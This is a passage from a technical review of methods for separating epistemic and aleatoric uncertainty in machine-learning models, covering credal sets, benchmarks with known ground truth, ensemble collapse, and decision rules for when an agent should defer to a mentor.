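For the photograph with candidates of 90% and 60%, any point between them is 0.15 away on average, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.15. It is the same for the candidates at 65% and 35%, as A5 requires. For the first photograph, the total is the average distance from certainty of cat, 0.25, and the aleatoric part is also 0.25. The parts therefore add up to 0.40, more than the total, which Wimmer and colleagues had named as one way out of their contradiction. Spreading a coin belief around its average never lowers the epistemic distance, so the weak version of A3 holds. A2 fails because the distance is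 0.25 for the flat belief but 0.5 for a coin with either two heads or two tails.

The idea extends to numerical outcomes. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning for an electricity network, where each candidate is a distribution over the future return. The paper uses squared distances, and the squared distance from a belief to a point mass is again an average over the candidates. If two candidates have the same shape but means of 4 and 6, the nearest point mass has a mean of 5 and the squared distance is 1, which is the variance of the means.

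### Sets of distributions without weights

A credal set is a set of first-order distributions that the learner considers possible, with no weights for how likely each one is. The set of all chances of heads $\theta$ from 0% to 100% represents total ignorance about a coin, and the single value 50% represents knowledge that the coin is fair. This way of representing ignorance works the same for $\theta$ and $\theta^2$, since both have the same full range, whereas a uniform distribution over $\theta$ is not uniform over $\theta^2$.

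The most common measures define total uncertainty as the highest entropy in the set, aleatoric uncertainty as the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the two. The table compares this difference with the width of the set.

| Possible chances of heads | Highest entropy (bits) | Lowest entropy (bits) | Gap (bits) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% to 70% | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.4 |
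| 50% to 90% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.4 |
| 0% to 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the aleatoric score is zero and the other two are at their maximum, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted for a learner with no data. The lowest entropy is a lower bound on the true noise if the set contains the true probabilities. The gap has the same fault as mutual information, because it more than quadruples between the second and third rows even though the width stays the same.

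*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the highest entropy satisfies the classical axioms for credal sets, which are separate from those of Wimmer and colleagues. The gap has no such axiomatic basis and no clear meaning except as a remainder. The generalised Hartley measure is a better-founded epistemic score. For every group of classes, it multiplies the logarithm of the group's size by the belief assigned to the group as a whole, then adds up the results. For two classes, this equals the width, measured in bits. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) claims that the width has better properties than the Hartley measure for two classes, but the two are equal in that case, so any advantage must come from the accompanying aleatoric measure.

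The Hartley measure requires a separate optimisation for each group of classes, so the computation grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes have 1,024 groups, and 100 classes have about $10^{30}$. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), which combines credal sets with evidential networks, rejects the measure for this reason and uses entropies. The 2024 scoring-rule paper proposes a family of measures that need less computation, in which epistemic uncertainty is the largest extra loss from predicting one member of the set when another is true. With two classes and the Brier score, this is twice the squared width. Under the zero-one loss, it is zero if every member of the set favours the same class.

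Researchers can build a credal set from an ordinary ensemble without further training. In their *probly* comparison, Hofman and colleagues did this by taking the lowest and highest probability that ten networks gave each class. The width of this range doesn't reflect how many networks agree. If nine networks give cat 90% and one gives it 10%, the width is 0.8, the same as if the networks split evenly between 90% and 10%, but the variance is 0.058 instead of 0.16. Adding networks can widen the range but never narrow it, so measured epistemic uncertainty tends to grow with the size of the ensemble.

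*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) reweights the ensemble instead. Each member's weight may rise or fall by a factor of up to $\delta$, and the credal set contains every resulting weighted average. For the two models at 90% and 60%, assuming they fit the data equally well, $\delta=2$ allows weights from 25% to 75% and gives a set from 67.5% to 82.5%. With $\delta=1$, the set contains only 75%. Shaker and Hüllermeier use $\delta=2$ by default and acknowledge that this setting strongly affects the reported uncertainty.

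The experiments used random forests on standard tabular datasets and rejected uncertain cases. The Hartley measure seemed to beat mutual information as an epistemic score, and the lowest entropy seemed to beat expected entropy as an aleatoric one. Scores computed as differences did poorly, and the total uncertainty scores were indistinguishable. Because the comparison relies on rejection curves, the later result about total uncertainty weakens it as evidence about the epistemic scores.

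Networks can also learn to output sets directly. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles trained to produce intervals detect unusual inputs better than standard ensembles and do about as well on ordinary ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) trains networks to assign belief to groups of classes. Across several types of model on CIFAR-10, entropy closely followed the confidence of the prediction, while a Hartley-style score for the size of the set hardly did. Set size therefore adds information beyond confidence, although this alone does not show that the information concerns ignorance.

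### When the second-order distribution is wrong

All of these formulas need a second-order distribution, a set or an ensemble as input, and both Sale and colleagues and the 2025 scoring-rule paper assume that this input is given. For a fair coin, the evidential loss with $\lambda=0.1$ drives a network towards Beta(6,6). The epistemic score for that distribution is 0.058 bits under the logarithmic loss, 0.038 under the Brier score, and 0.113 under both the zero-one loss and the distance measure. None of these scores falls as the training set grows.

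The new scores also miss an error that all the members of an ensemble share. If ten networks all give a fox a 95% chance of being a cat, the variance, $C_k$, the distance and the width are all zero, and reweighting the networks still gives 95%. Gillis and Trappenberg relay a warning that this may become more common in large models, where members that look independent can share so much structure that they behave like a much smaller ensemble.

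## Experiments on whether the two uncertainties can be separated

A designer who has chosen a method and a formula still needs to check whether the epistemic and aleatoric scores measure different things. Real data rarely allow a direct check, because nobody knows the true label probabilities or how uncertain a model's estimate of them should be. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generate the ground truth themselves, so they can compute both uncertainties and compare each method's scores with them.

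### A benchmark with known answers

Wizgall and colleagues keep the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and replace the outputs. For each task they draw a function from a known prior, compute its value at every input and add noise of known variance. Conditioning the same prior on the training sample gives a reference posterior, which contains the functions an ideal reasoner would still consider possible, with their probabilities. The total uncertainty of a trained model's prediction $\hat y$ is its expected squared error over those functions. Let $m$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and noise variance that a function assigns to an input, and let $\bar m$ be the posterior average of $m$. The expected error is then

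$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(m)+(\bar m-\hat y)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose a distance reading has a noise variance of 1, the means that are plausible given the data are centred on 5 metres with a variance of 0.2, and the network predicts 5.5 metres. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.2 + 0.5² = 0.45. Methods that measure only the spread of a posterior estimate the 0.2 and leave out the half-metre error. Defining epistemic uncertainty by the model's actual error ignores the spread instead. If the true mean happened to be 5.5 metres, the epistemic uncertainty would be zero, although the data could not have shown that the prediction was right.

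Wizgall and colleagues ran 17 methods, with ten random seeds each, on 312 tasks built from three families of prior, four noise patterns and two ways of covering the input space with training data. The methods included ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations, tree ensembles, evidential regression and Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian models that place a distribution directly over functions. The researchers measured the rank correlation between each method's score and the true value. This correlation is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

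The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. A variational latent Gaussian process and a neural network with a Gaussian process as its last layer performed best on both. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods, along with one designed to predict the model's error directly. Every method's epistemic score agreed better with the posterior variance than with the full epistemic uncertainty, so the methods tend not to capture the gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction the data would support.

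The ranking of methods changed little across datasets, noise patterns and priors, although methods did somewhat better when the true function came from a prior like their own. The benchmark covers only regression, and its neural-network priors use small networks. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so a method could reach a correlation of 1 while reporting a tenth of the true uncertainty at every input. An agent that used those estimates with a threshold based on the true values would ask far too rarely.

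Spectral normalisation limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. In these networks, it prevented feature collapse, in which distant inputs are mapped to nearly the same features, a problem Shen and colleagues saw in posterior networks. For four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from the features of a single network, it raised the correlation with the true value by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay, another form of regularisation, gave at most half that gain. Spectral normalisation made no difference for ensembles and dropout, which measure disagreement between models.

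### How closely the two estimates move together

A score for total uncertainty would correlate with both true epistemic and true aleatoric uncertainty, so good correlations alone do not show that a method separates them. Wizgall and colleagues therefore also compare the correlation between a method's two estimates with the correlation between the two true quantities. These are related because noisy readings give less information about the mean. In the benchmark, noise variance and posterior variance had an average correlation of 0.42. The table shows how far the correlation between some methods' estimates exceeds the true correlation under two definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

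| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Excess, epistemic = posterior variance | Excess, epistemic = variance plus prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, normal-inverse-gamma output | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Network with Gaussian-process layer | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
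| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

The boosted trees rank inputs identically by both scores. Under the formulas for deep evidential regression, the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, so this would happen if $\nu$ hardly varied between inputs. The ensemble has the lowest correlation in the table, but it isn't the most accurate method. Its two estimates can be nearly unrelated and still be poor.

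Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found much stronger correlations in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and applied the entropy formula to the twelve that produce a second-order distribution, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations and evidential networks. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Some correlation is unavoidable on ImageNet because ambiguous kinds of image are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of no more than 0.45.

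Since then, comparisons with known answers have suggested that the problem is smaller, at least in regression. Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, conclude that estimated correlations exceed the true ones by less than the 2024 study suggested if epistemic uncertainty means posterior variance. Their benchmark has no classifiers, so it does not overturn the ImageNet result. The entropy formula also makes high correlations likely in classification. The two scores add up to the entropy of the averaged prediction. If that prediction gives 99% to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, neither score can exceed 0.18 bits, however the remaining 1% is spread. A large image classifier is confident about most photographs, so both scores are low for those photographs. In regression, noise variance and epistemic variance are not linked in this way.

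Mucsányi and colleagues did find one pair of scores with a correlation of only 0.15. The pair was the entropy of an ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The distance carried no information about ambiguity, as judged by disagreement between human annotators, and was the best score for detecting corrupted images. But Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and it was no longer ahead at the next severity level. For ambiguity, no method was clearly better than the others, and almost all had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement.

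A low correlation on one dataset can also be a coincidence, so *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) changes the two sources of uncertainty one at a time. As the training set shrinks, the epistemic score should follow the rise in the model's error and the aleatoric score should not. As the share of random labels grows, the reverse should hold. The study combines the departures from these four requirements into a single error. The aleatoric score nearly always followed label noise, so testing only that requirement would make most methods look successful. The study compared two ways of splitting uncertainty, and the entropy formula had the lower error. This result is compatible with the high correlations on ImageNet, because a method's two scores can respond correctly to a change in the data and still be correlated across images.

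In the label-noise test described earlier, Toure and Stephens treat a ratio above 0.3 as a sign that noise has substantially contaminated the epistemic score. Only their networks built on a fixed pretrained network exceed that threshold.

### Tests through other tasks

When the true uncertainties are unknown, researchers usually judge an epistemic score by how well it detects unusual inputs. Wizgall and colleagues checked this practice by training on white wines and using each method's epistemic score to pick out red ones. Red wines differ so much from white ones in their chemical measurements that distance alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.98. The ranking of methods on this task closely matched their ranking against the true uncertainties.

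The result changed when they compared red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. Reds still had unusual combinations of features, and a classifier trained on both colours could distinguish reds from whites with an AUROC of 0.95. The ensemble now came first at 0.67, while the two best methods in the main benchmark scored 0.55 and 0.53, close to chance. The new ranking had little or no relation to the ranking by true uncertainty. An agent's epistemic score may therefore detect one kind of unfamiliar situation but miss another.

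The *probly* comparison by Hofman and colleagues covers three tasks. When methods could abstain on uncertain ImageNet photographs, few beat an ordinary single network. Those that did included both second-order distributions and credal sets, which suggests that building a good ensemble matters more than how one represents its disagreement. Deep ensembles clearly beat the single network at detecting images far from the training data, so disagreement among their members does help with that task. Evidential networks did badly on both tasks, as described earlier.

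The third task was choosing which examples to label, where epistemic uncertainty should have its clearest advantage. On two tabular datasets, most methods did no better than a plain network that picked examples at random, and none beat a plain network that picked the examples with the smallest probability gap between its two most likely classes. Picking by total uncertainty consistently worked better than picking by epistemic uncertainty. The ensembles did best on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they predict better. Even when they picked examples at random, they matched the plain network that used the probability gap.

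These results show that a designer can't assume the epistemic score will be the useful one, but they don't show that the epistemic estimates were wrong. Wizgall and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that even perfect epistemic uncertainty need not be the best score for detection or for choosing which data to label. Hofman and colleagues also give an example in which the split behaves as intended. They ran a random forest on a stream of data whose inputs abruptly moved to a new region with noisier labels. The epistemic score spiked and then fell as the forest learned the region, while the aleatoric score stayed high. An agent that consulted a mentor during the spike would have done so at about the right time, although one stream is only an illustration.

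### Nineteen combinations for medical images

Methods for modelling noise and methods for modelling ignorance are often separate components that a designer can combine. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They used lung scans, scans of nose and throat tumours, and photographs of the retina. Four or five experts had outlined the relevant structure in each image, so their disagreement gives a measure of ambiguity.

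Christensen and colleagues give each task the score that theory recommends. Epistemic uncertainty should detect unusual images, aleatoric uncertainty should match disagreement between the experts, and total uncertainty should give calibrated confidence. Let $U_c$ be the performance of the recommended score on a task and $U_i$ that of the alternative. Their entanglement measure is

$$\Delta=s\,\frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i)-\pi/4}{\pi/4},$$

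where $s$ is 1 if higher performance values are better and −1 if lower ones are. If the epistemic score detects unusual images with an AUROC of 0.8 and the aleatoric score with 0.6, $\Delta$ is 0.18. If the two do equally well, it is 0. The measure depends only on performance, so two independent scores that happened to be equally useful would also get 0. Christensen and colleagues accordingly advise against reading much into its absolute value and use it to compare combinations on the same data.

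The recommended score performed best for most combinations and tasks. Ensembles did best on both performance and $\Delta$, and an ensemble of five ordinary softmax networks was the best overall choice. But for methods other than ensembles, success in detecting unusual images depended partly on the component that models noise, which should be irrelevant to that task. This suggests that the two uncertainties were partly mixed.

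The epistemic score was also very small. Even on the unusual images, its average was less than a fifth of the aleatoric average for every combination with an epistemic component, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues tried multiplying the epistemic score by a constant before adding the two, but this did not help. Multiplying by a constant does not change which images have the highest epistemic scores, so it adds no information. The study did not include evidential networks.

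### Collapse in larger models

A model with plenty of data may correctly have a small epistemic score. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes how the score can also shrink without the model learning anything new. He replaces each member of an ensemble with the average of several networks and measures the disagreement between those averages.

Suppose that networks trained from different starting weights give a photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their mutual information is about 0.12 bits. If each member is instead the average of four such networks, the standard deviation halves and the mutual information falls to about 0.03 bits. With 16 networks per member it is about 0.007 bits. The total uncertainty is 1 bit throughout, and all the networks have seen the same data. The missing disagreement is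 still present inside the members, since the mutual information of the full set of networks is the sum of two parts:

$$I(Y;\text{network})=I(Y;\text{group})+I(Y;\text{network}\mid\text{group}).$$

As the groups grow, their averages converge and the first term on the right tends to zero. An agent with a threshold of 0.05 bits would ask its mentor about the photograph if its ensemble consisted of single networks, but not if it consisted of averages of four networks.

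Kirsch split 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero, and those photographs became slightly harder to detect. He found the same effect with random forests, so it is not specific to neural networks.

Large networks may show the same effect without being grouped into ensembles. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits. As he made the networks wider, mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, but accuracy hardly changed. He hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal units and so acts like an ensemble itself, but notes that other explanations are possible. He also points to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function.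 In the usual form of that theory, however, each network's random initial output still influences its final predictions, so some disagreement can remain at infinite width.

This collapse matters most when a threshold is fixed in advance. In the digit experiment, the wider ensembles separated clothing from digits slightly better than the narrow ones did, even though the average gap between the two groups' scores shrank. Someone who only ranks inputs would notice no harm. But if a designer set a threshold on a small model and later switched to a larger one, the agent would ask less often, with no gain in accuracy to justify it. The designer would have to reset the threshold after every change of architecture, using inputs on which the agent should ask.

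Kirsch also tried to recover the lost disagreement by extracting ten overlapping sub-networks from one wide network trained on digits, chosen to differ as much as possible while still classifying well. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks of the same width, so a single network can supply about as much disagreement as an ensemble. But that ensemble was one of those with a low score, so the method did not clearly undo the collapse. The sub-networks' averaged predictions also detected clothing less well than the original network did.

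For large pretrained image models, Kirsch removed the step that averages over regions of the image and treated each region's prediction as a member of an ensemble. With the largest ensembles from standard architectures, accuracy improved more as he rejected uncertain images, but calibration got worse. He calls the results "mixed but promising".

### Learning ambiguity from annotators

The clearest separation so far comes from *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026). Its text classifier first predicts concepts that a person can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and then predicts the overall label from them. Five small predictors on top of a shared language model estimate the probability of each concept. The range of their estimates forms a credal set, and their variance is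 the epistemic score. A separate output, trained on how often annotators disagreed, gives the aleatoric score.

On restaurant reviews, the epistemic score correlated at 0.29 with the model's errors, and the aleatoric score correlated at 0.785 with the share of annotators who could not tell whether a concept applied. The best correlations among baselines in the same accuracy range were 0.20 and 0.36, and those of an evidential network were 0.14 and 0.29. Mukherjee and colleagues also split the reviews at the median of each score and measured accuracy in the four groups.

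| | Low aleatoric score | High aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic score | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| High epistemic score | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower when the epistemic score was high, whatever the aleatoric score was, and slightly higher when the aleatoric score was high. So an agent that used the epistemic score to decide when to ask would have referred the cases it was most likely to get wrong.

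The gain in the aleatoric score comes mainly from the extra labels, which the baselines did not have. Mukherjee and colleagues show this by training the aleatoric output in other ways.

| Source of the aleatoric score | Correlation with annotators' uncertainty | Correlation of the epistemic score with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels showing annotators' uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.287 |
| Noise level learned from ordinary labels | 0.523 | 0.279 |
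| Entropy, without such labels | 0.412 | 0.281 |
| No separate output | 0.356 | 0.285 |

The epistemic score stayed the same throughout. It improved instead with more predictors and greater differences between them, from 0.189 with three predictors to 0.312 with fifteen. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two scores cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters. That claim is too strong, since separate outputs can still learn to rank inputs alike, but the experiment supports the weaker claim that changing one score does not change the other.

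The method did less well on a dataset with 28 emotions, where the correlations were 0.07 with errors and 0.20 with annotators' disagreement. Even on the reviews, an epistemic correlation of about 0.3 leaves many errors undetected. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy on the reviews by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the highest epistemic scores. This comparison is hard to interpret because they describe correcting the top five concepts, but the dataset has only four, so both rules should have corrected all of them.

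The annotators probably marked many details as unknown because the reviews didn't mention them. They marked the restaurant's noise level as unknown in 76% of cases, but the quality of the food in only 25%. As with the location of the house, a mentor who had been to the restaurant could supply the missing information.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) extends the approach by training the epistemic score on reducible prediction error and the aleatoric score on persistent disagreement between labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially lowered the correlation between the scores without reducing accuracy. Like Johnson and colleagues' paired-label method, it depends on several judgements of the same input, at least during training.

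The Gaussian-process methods that did best on the tabular benchmark had no repeated labels. They assume that the output changes smoothly with the input, so they can use readings at nearby inputs in place of repeated readings at one input. For text and photographs, where changing a few words or pixels can change the label, the designer must either learn features in which nearby inputs are alike, as spectral normalisation is meant to do, or collect repeated labels.

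## What a decision to ask for help depends on

Separating the two uncertainties is worth the effort only if it changes what the agent should do. Decision theory offers a direct way to find out. Suppose an agent can either act itself or hand the decision to a mentor at a cost $c$, measured in the same units as its losses. Write $\ell(a,y)$ for the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $m$ for the action the mentor would take. The agent knows neither $y$ nor $m$ in advance, so it averages over both. It should ask when

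$$\underbrace{\min_a\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(a,y)]}_{\text{agent's expected loss}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(m,y)]}_{\text{mentor's expected loss}}>c.$$

The left side is the gain from asking. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe the same rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of agents built on language models, and point out that the best policy does not hand over the cases where the agent is most uncertain. Suppose the agent misreads 45% of blurred scans and the mentor misreads 40%, while on unusual but sharp scans the agent misreads 20% and the mentor 2%. If asking a question is as bad as making 0.08 errors, the agent should read the blurred scans itself, because the gain from asking is only 0.05, and ask about the sharp ones, where the gain is 0.18.

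### Rejection at a fixed cost

The rule is simplest when the mentor's expected loss is the same for every input, because a designer can then add it to the penalty for asking, and only the agent's own expected loss varies between inputs. For example, if the mentor errs on 5% of inputs of every kind and each question carries a penalty of 0.03, handing over a case has a total expected loss of 0.08.

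Chow (1957) treated the machine recognition of characters as a decision of this type, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also by Chow, describes the best rejection rule. Under zero-one loss, the system should refuse to answer when

$$1-\max_k\bar\theta_k>c,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the averaged prediction. The spread of the second-order distribution does not appear. The Dirichlet concentrations (7, 2, 1) and (70, 20, 10) both give an average of 70% cat, so the expected loss is 0.3 for both and the agent should ask if a question costs less than that. The vacuity of the first is ten times that of the second, but this makes no difference.

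*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule for any loss, which is to reject a prediction when its expected loss reaches the penalty for rejecting. For a distance prediction under squared error, the expected loss is the total variance. All the epistemic-aleatoric splits that deep evidential regression cannot tell apart have the same total variance, so with a fixed penalty they lead to the same decision.

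Errors in an agent's probability estimate affect its decision to ask for help only if they move the estimate across the decision threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. The system answers if one class has a probability above 80% and rejects otherwise, so it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%.

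Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system rejects cases at each threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% makes the agent hand over 300 more of its 10,000 cases. Each has between a 10% and a 20% chance of error, so the change removes between 30 and 60 expected errors. Adding up the expected errors removed at each such step, down to a threshold of zero, gives the error rate without any labels.

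The calculation and the rule both require correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a network is right only 80% of the time when it reports a 90% chance of cat, an agent whose cost of asking is 0.15 would act on those predictions when it should ask. Raising the threshold for cats alone would correct this.

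A designer may also be unable to assign a cost to asking for help. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses an alternative in which the designer sets the highest acceptable error rate on the cases the system handles, and the system handles as many as it can within that limit. Someone still has to choose a number, but an error rate may be easier to agree on than the value of an expert's time.

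### A mentor who knows the probabilities

The split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can matter when the mentor's expected loss varies between inputs, as it often does. Suppose an agent must call a coin toss, with a loss of 1 for a wrong call, and the mentor knows the coin's true chance of heads $\theta$. The mentor calls the more likely side and is wrong with probability $\min(\theta,1-\theta)$, which averages 0.25 under a flat belief about $\theta$. The agent alone can only guess, with an expected loss of 0.5, so asking reduces the expected loss by 0.25.

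The table gives the gain for the five beliefs about a coin considered earlier. Where a belief includes two values, each is equally likely.

| Belief about the chance of heads | Agent's expected loss | Gain from asking | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Any value equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.279 |
| Either 0% or 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either 40% or 60% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.029 |
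| Either 0% or 20% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.108 |

The gain is the epistemic part of the uncertainty under zero-one loss, as Hofman and colleagues define it. Chow's rule gives the same decision for the first four rows because the agent's own loss is the same in all of them.

The gain, like mutual information, is lower for the flat belief than for the belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails. This ranking is correct for deciding when to ask for help, although Wimmer and colleagues regarded it as a fault. The mentor's knowledge removes every error for the coin with two identical sides but only half of the errors for the other coin. An agent that could ask about only one of the two coins would make more errors if it followed a measure that gave the flat belief the highest score.

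Mutual information leads to the wrong decision in the last two rows. Suppose asking adds 0.05 to the loss, and the agent asks when mutual information exceeds 0.05 bits. It would ask about the coin with a 0% or 20% chance of heads, although the best call is tails either way. It would not ask about the coin with a 40% or 60% chance, where the answer would prevent one error in every ten calls. The epistemic part is therefore useful for deciding when to ask only if the designer computes it from the loss for the decision the agent makes.

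The gains in the table are also only the gains the agent expects, given its belief. *DEUP* (2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the amount by which a predictor's true expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable one. This excess is the actual gain from consulting a mentor who knows the probabilities. For a fair coin, the actual gain is zero whatever the agent believes, so an agent with a flat belief overestimates it by 0.25.

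### A spread that comes from the designer's settings

More data should correct this overestimate, but for a fair coin the outer logarithmic loss with the full penalty drives an evidential network towards Beta$(n,n)$ with $n=1+1/2\lambda$, whatever the number of tosses. Under zero-one loss, the gain that an agent computes from Beta$(n,n)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big|\theta-\tfrac12\big|=\binom{2n}{n}\frac{1}{2^{2n+1}},$$

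which is 0.113 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.039 at $\lambda=0.01$. The next table compares these values with those of a learner that starts from a flat belief and counts tosses exactly.

| Tosses seen | Exact counting | Evidential, $\lambda=0.1$ | Evidential, $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.083 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.039 |
| 12 heads, 12 tails | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.039 |
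| 50 heads, 50 tails | 0.039 | 0.113 | 0.039 |
| 5,000 heads, 5,000 tails | 0.004 | 0.113 | 0.039 |

Suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.08, where a wrong call counts as 1. The exact learner asks after ten tosses and has stopped by toss 24. The network with $\lambda=0.1$ would still ask after 10,000 tosses. Over the next 1,000, its questions would add a penalty equal to 80 wrong calls, though a mentor who knows that the coin is fair could not prevent any wrong calls. The network with $\lambda=0.01$ would not ask at any point in the table, even after ten tosses, when the exact learner does.

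The first row shows a different failure. After one head, training loss is lowest at Beta(11,1) for $\lambda=0.1$ and Beta(101,1) for $\lambda=0.01$, so both networks put almost all their probability on the coin favouring heads, and neither triggers a request for help.

Chow's rule doesn't use the spread, but $\lambda$ still affects its result. Suppose a photograph certainly shows a cat, so the true expected loss is zero. At $\lambda=0.1$ the three-class target is (11, 1, 1), which gives an expected loss of 0.154. An agent that asks its mentor whenever the expected loss exceeds 0.08 would ask about every clear photograph. At $\lambda=0.01$ the computed loss is 0.019, and the agent would act without asking.

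### A mentor who sees more than the agent

The mentor in the coin example knows the probabilities given what the agent sees. A human mentor may also have information the agent lacks. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) defines the problem so that the expert may see more than the classifier does, and the loss for deferring is the expert's error plus a penalty for the query.

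The agent that uses price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month might have enough records to know that one kind of house has exactly a 50% chance. Its epistemic uncertainty is then zero and its expected loss is 0.5. The mentor knows the location. If half of these houses are in districts where 90% sell and the rest are in districts where 10% sell, the mentor errs only 10% of the time, so the gain from asking is 0.4. If the rates are 60% and 40% instead, the gain is 0.1. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the agent should ask in the first case but not in the second, although its own probabilities are the same in both.

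So a score computed from the agent's second-order distribution can only set limits on the gain from asking for help, even when that distribution is exactly right. The gain is at most the agent's total expected loss if losses are never negative, and at least the epistemic part if the mentor knows at least the true probabilities and uses them well. For the coin under a flat belief, the agent should ask such a mentor if asking adds less than 0.25 to its loss, and should never ask any mentor if asking adds more than 0.5. Between those values, the decision depends on what else the mentor can see, which the designer has to learn from cases the mentor has already handled.

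*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes a similar point about Chow's rule. It adjusts the label probabilities according to the expert's loss on each label before applying the threshold. The system then defers when the labels are ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, rather than whenever they are ambiguous.

The common advice to ask only about epistemic uncertainty can be backwards when the mentor is the person who gave the instructions. If a user tells an agent to book a table on Friday but leaves out the time, knowing more about restaurants won't tell the agent what time the user wants. Lin and colleagues class this doubt as aleatoric and describe a method that questions the user when ambiguity outweighs ignorance. They also describe choosing the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about what the user wants, and asking it only if the answer is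 worth the interruption. Asking users about facts they may not know annoys them without helping, and the agent can often look those facts up. The useful label for a doubt is therefore the source that could resolve it, and "aleatoric" and "epistemic" identify that source only if every source has the same inputs as the agent.

### A mentor who makes mistakes

If the coin mentor knows the bias but gives the wrong call with probability $e$, perhaps through inattention, the gain from asking is multiplied by $1-2e$ for any belief with an average of 50%. With $e=0.1$, it falls from 0.25 to 0.2 for the flat belief, and from 0.5 to 0.4 for the coin with two identical sides.

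For other beliefs, asking a fallible mentor can increase errors. If the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, an agent that always calls tails is wrong 10% of the time. If the mentor is wrong 18% of the time, deferring to it raises the error rate by 8 percentage points, even when asking carries no penalty. An epistemic score cannot represent this increase in errors because the score is never negative.

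This harm occurs only if the agent must carry out the mentor's answer. If the agent can treat the answer as advice, it can still call tails. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) proves that the option of buying advice never raises the lowest achievable expected cost, because the agent can still act without advice. Advice is worth buying only if it reduces the expected cost by more than its fee. For this coin it is worth nothing, since tails is the better call whatever the mentor says. However, an agent can use advice safely only if it has a realistic idea of how reliable the mentor is, and an overconfident agent will discard good advice.

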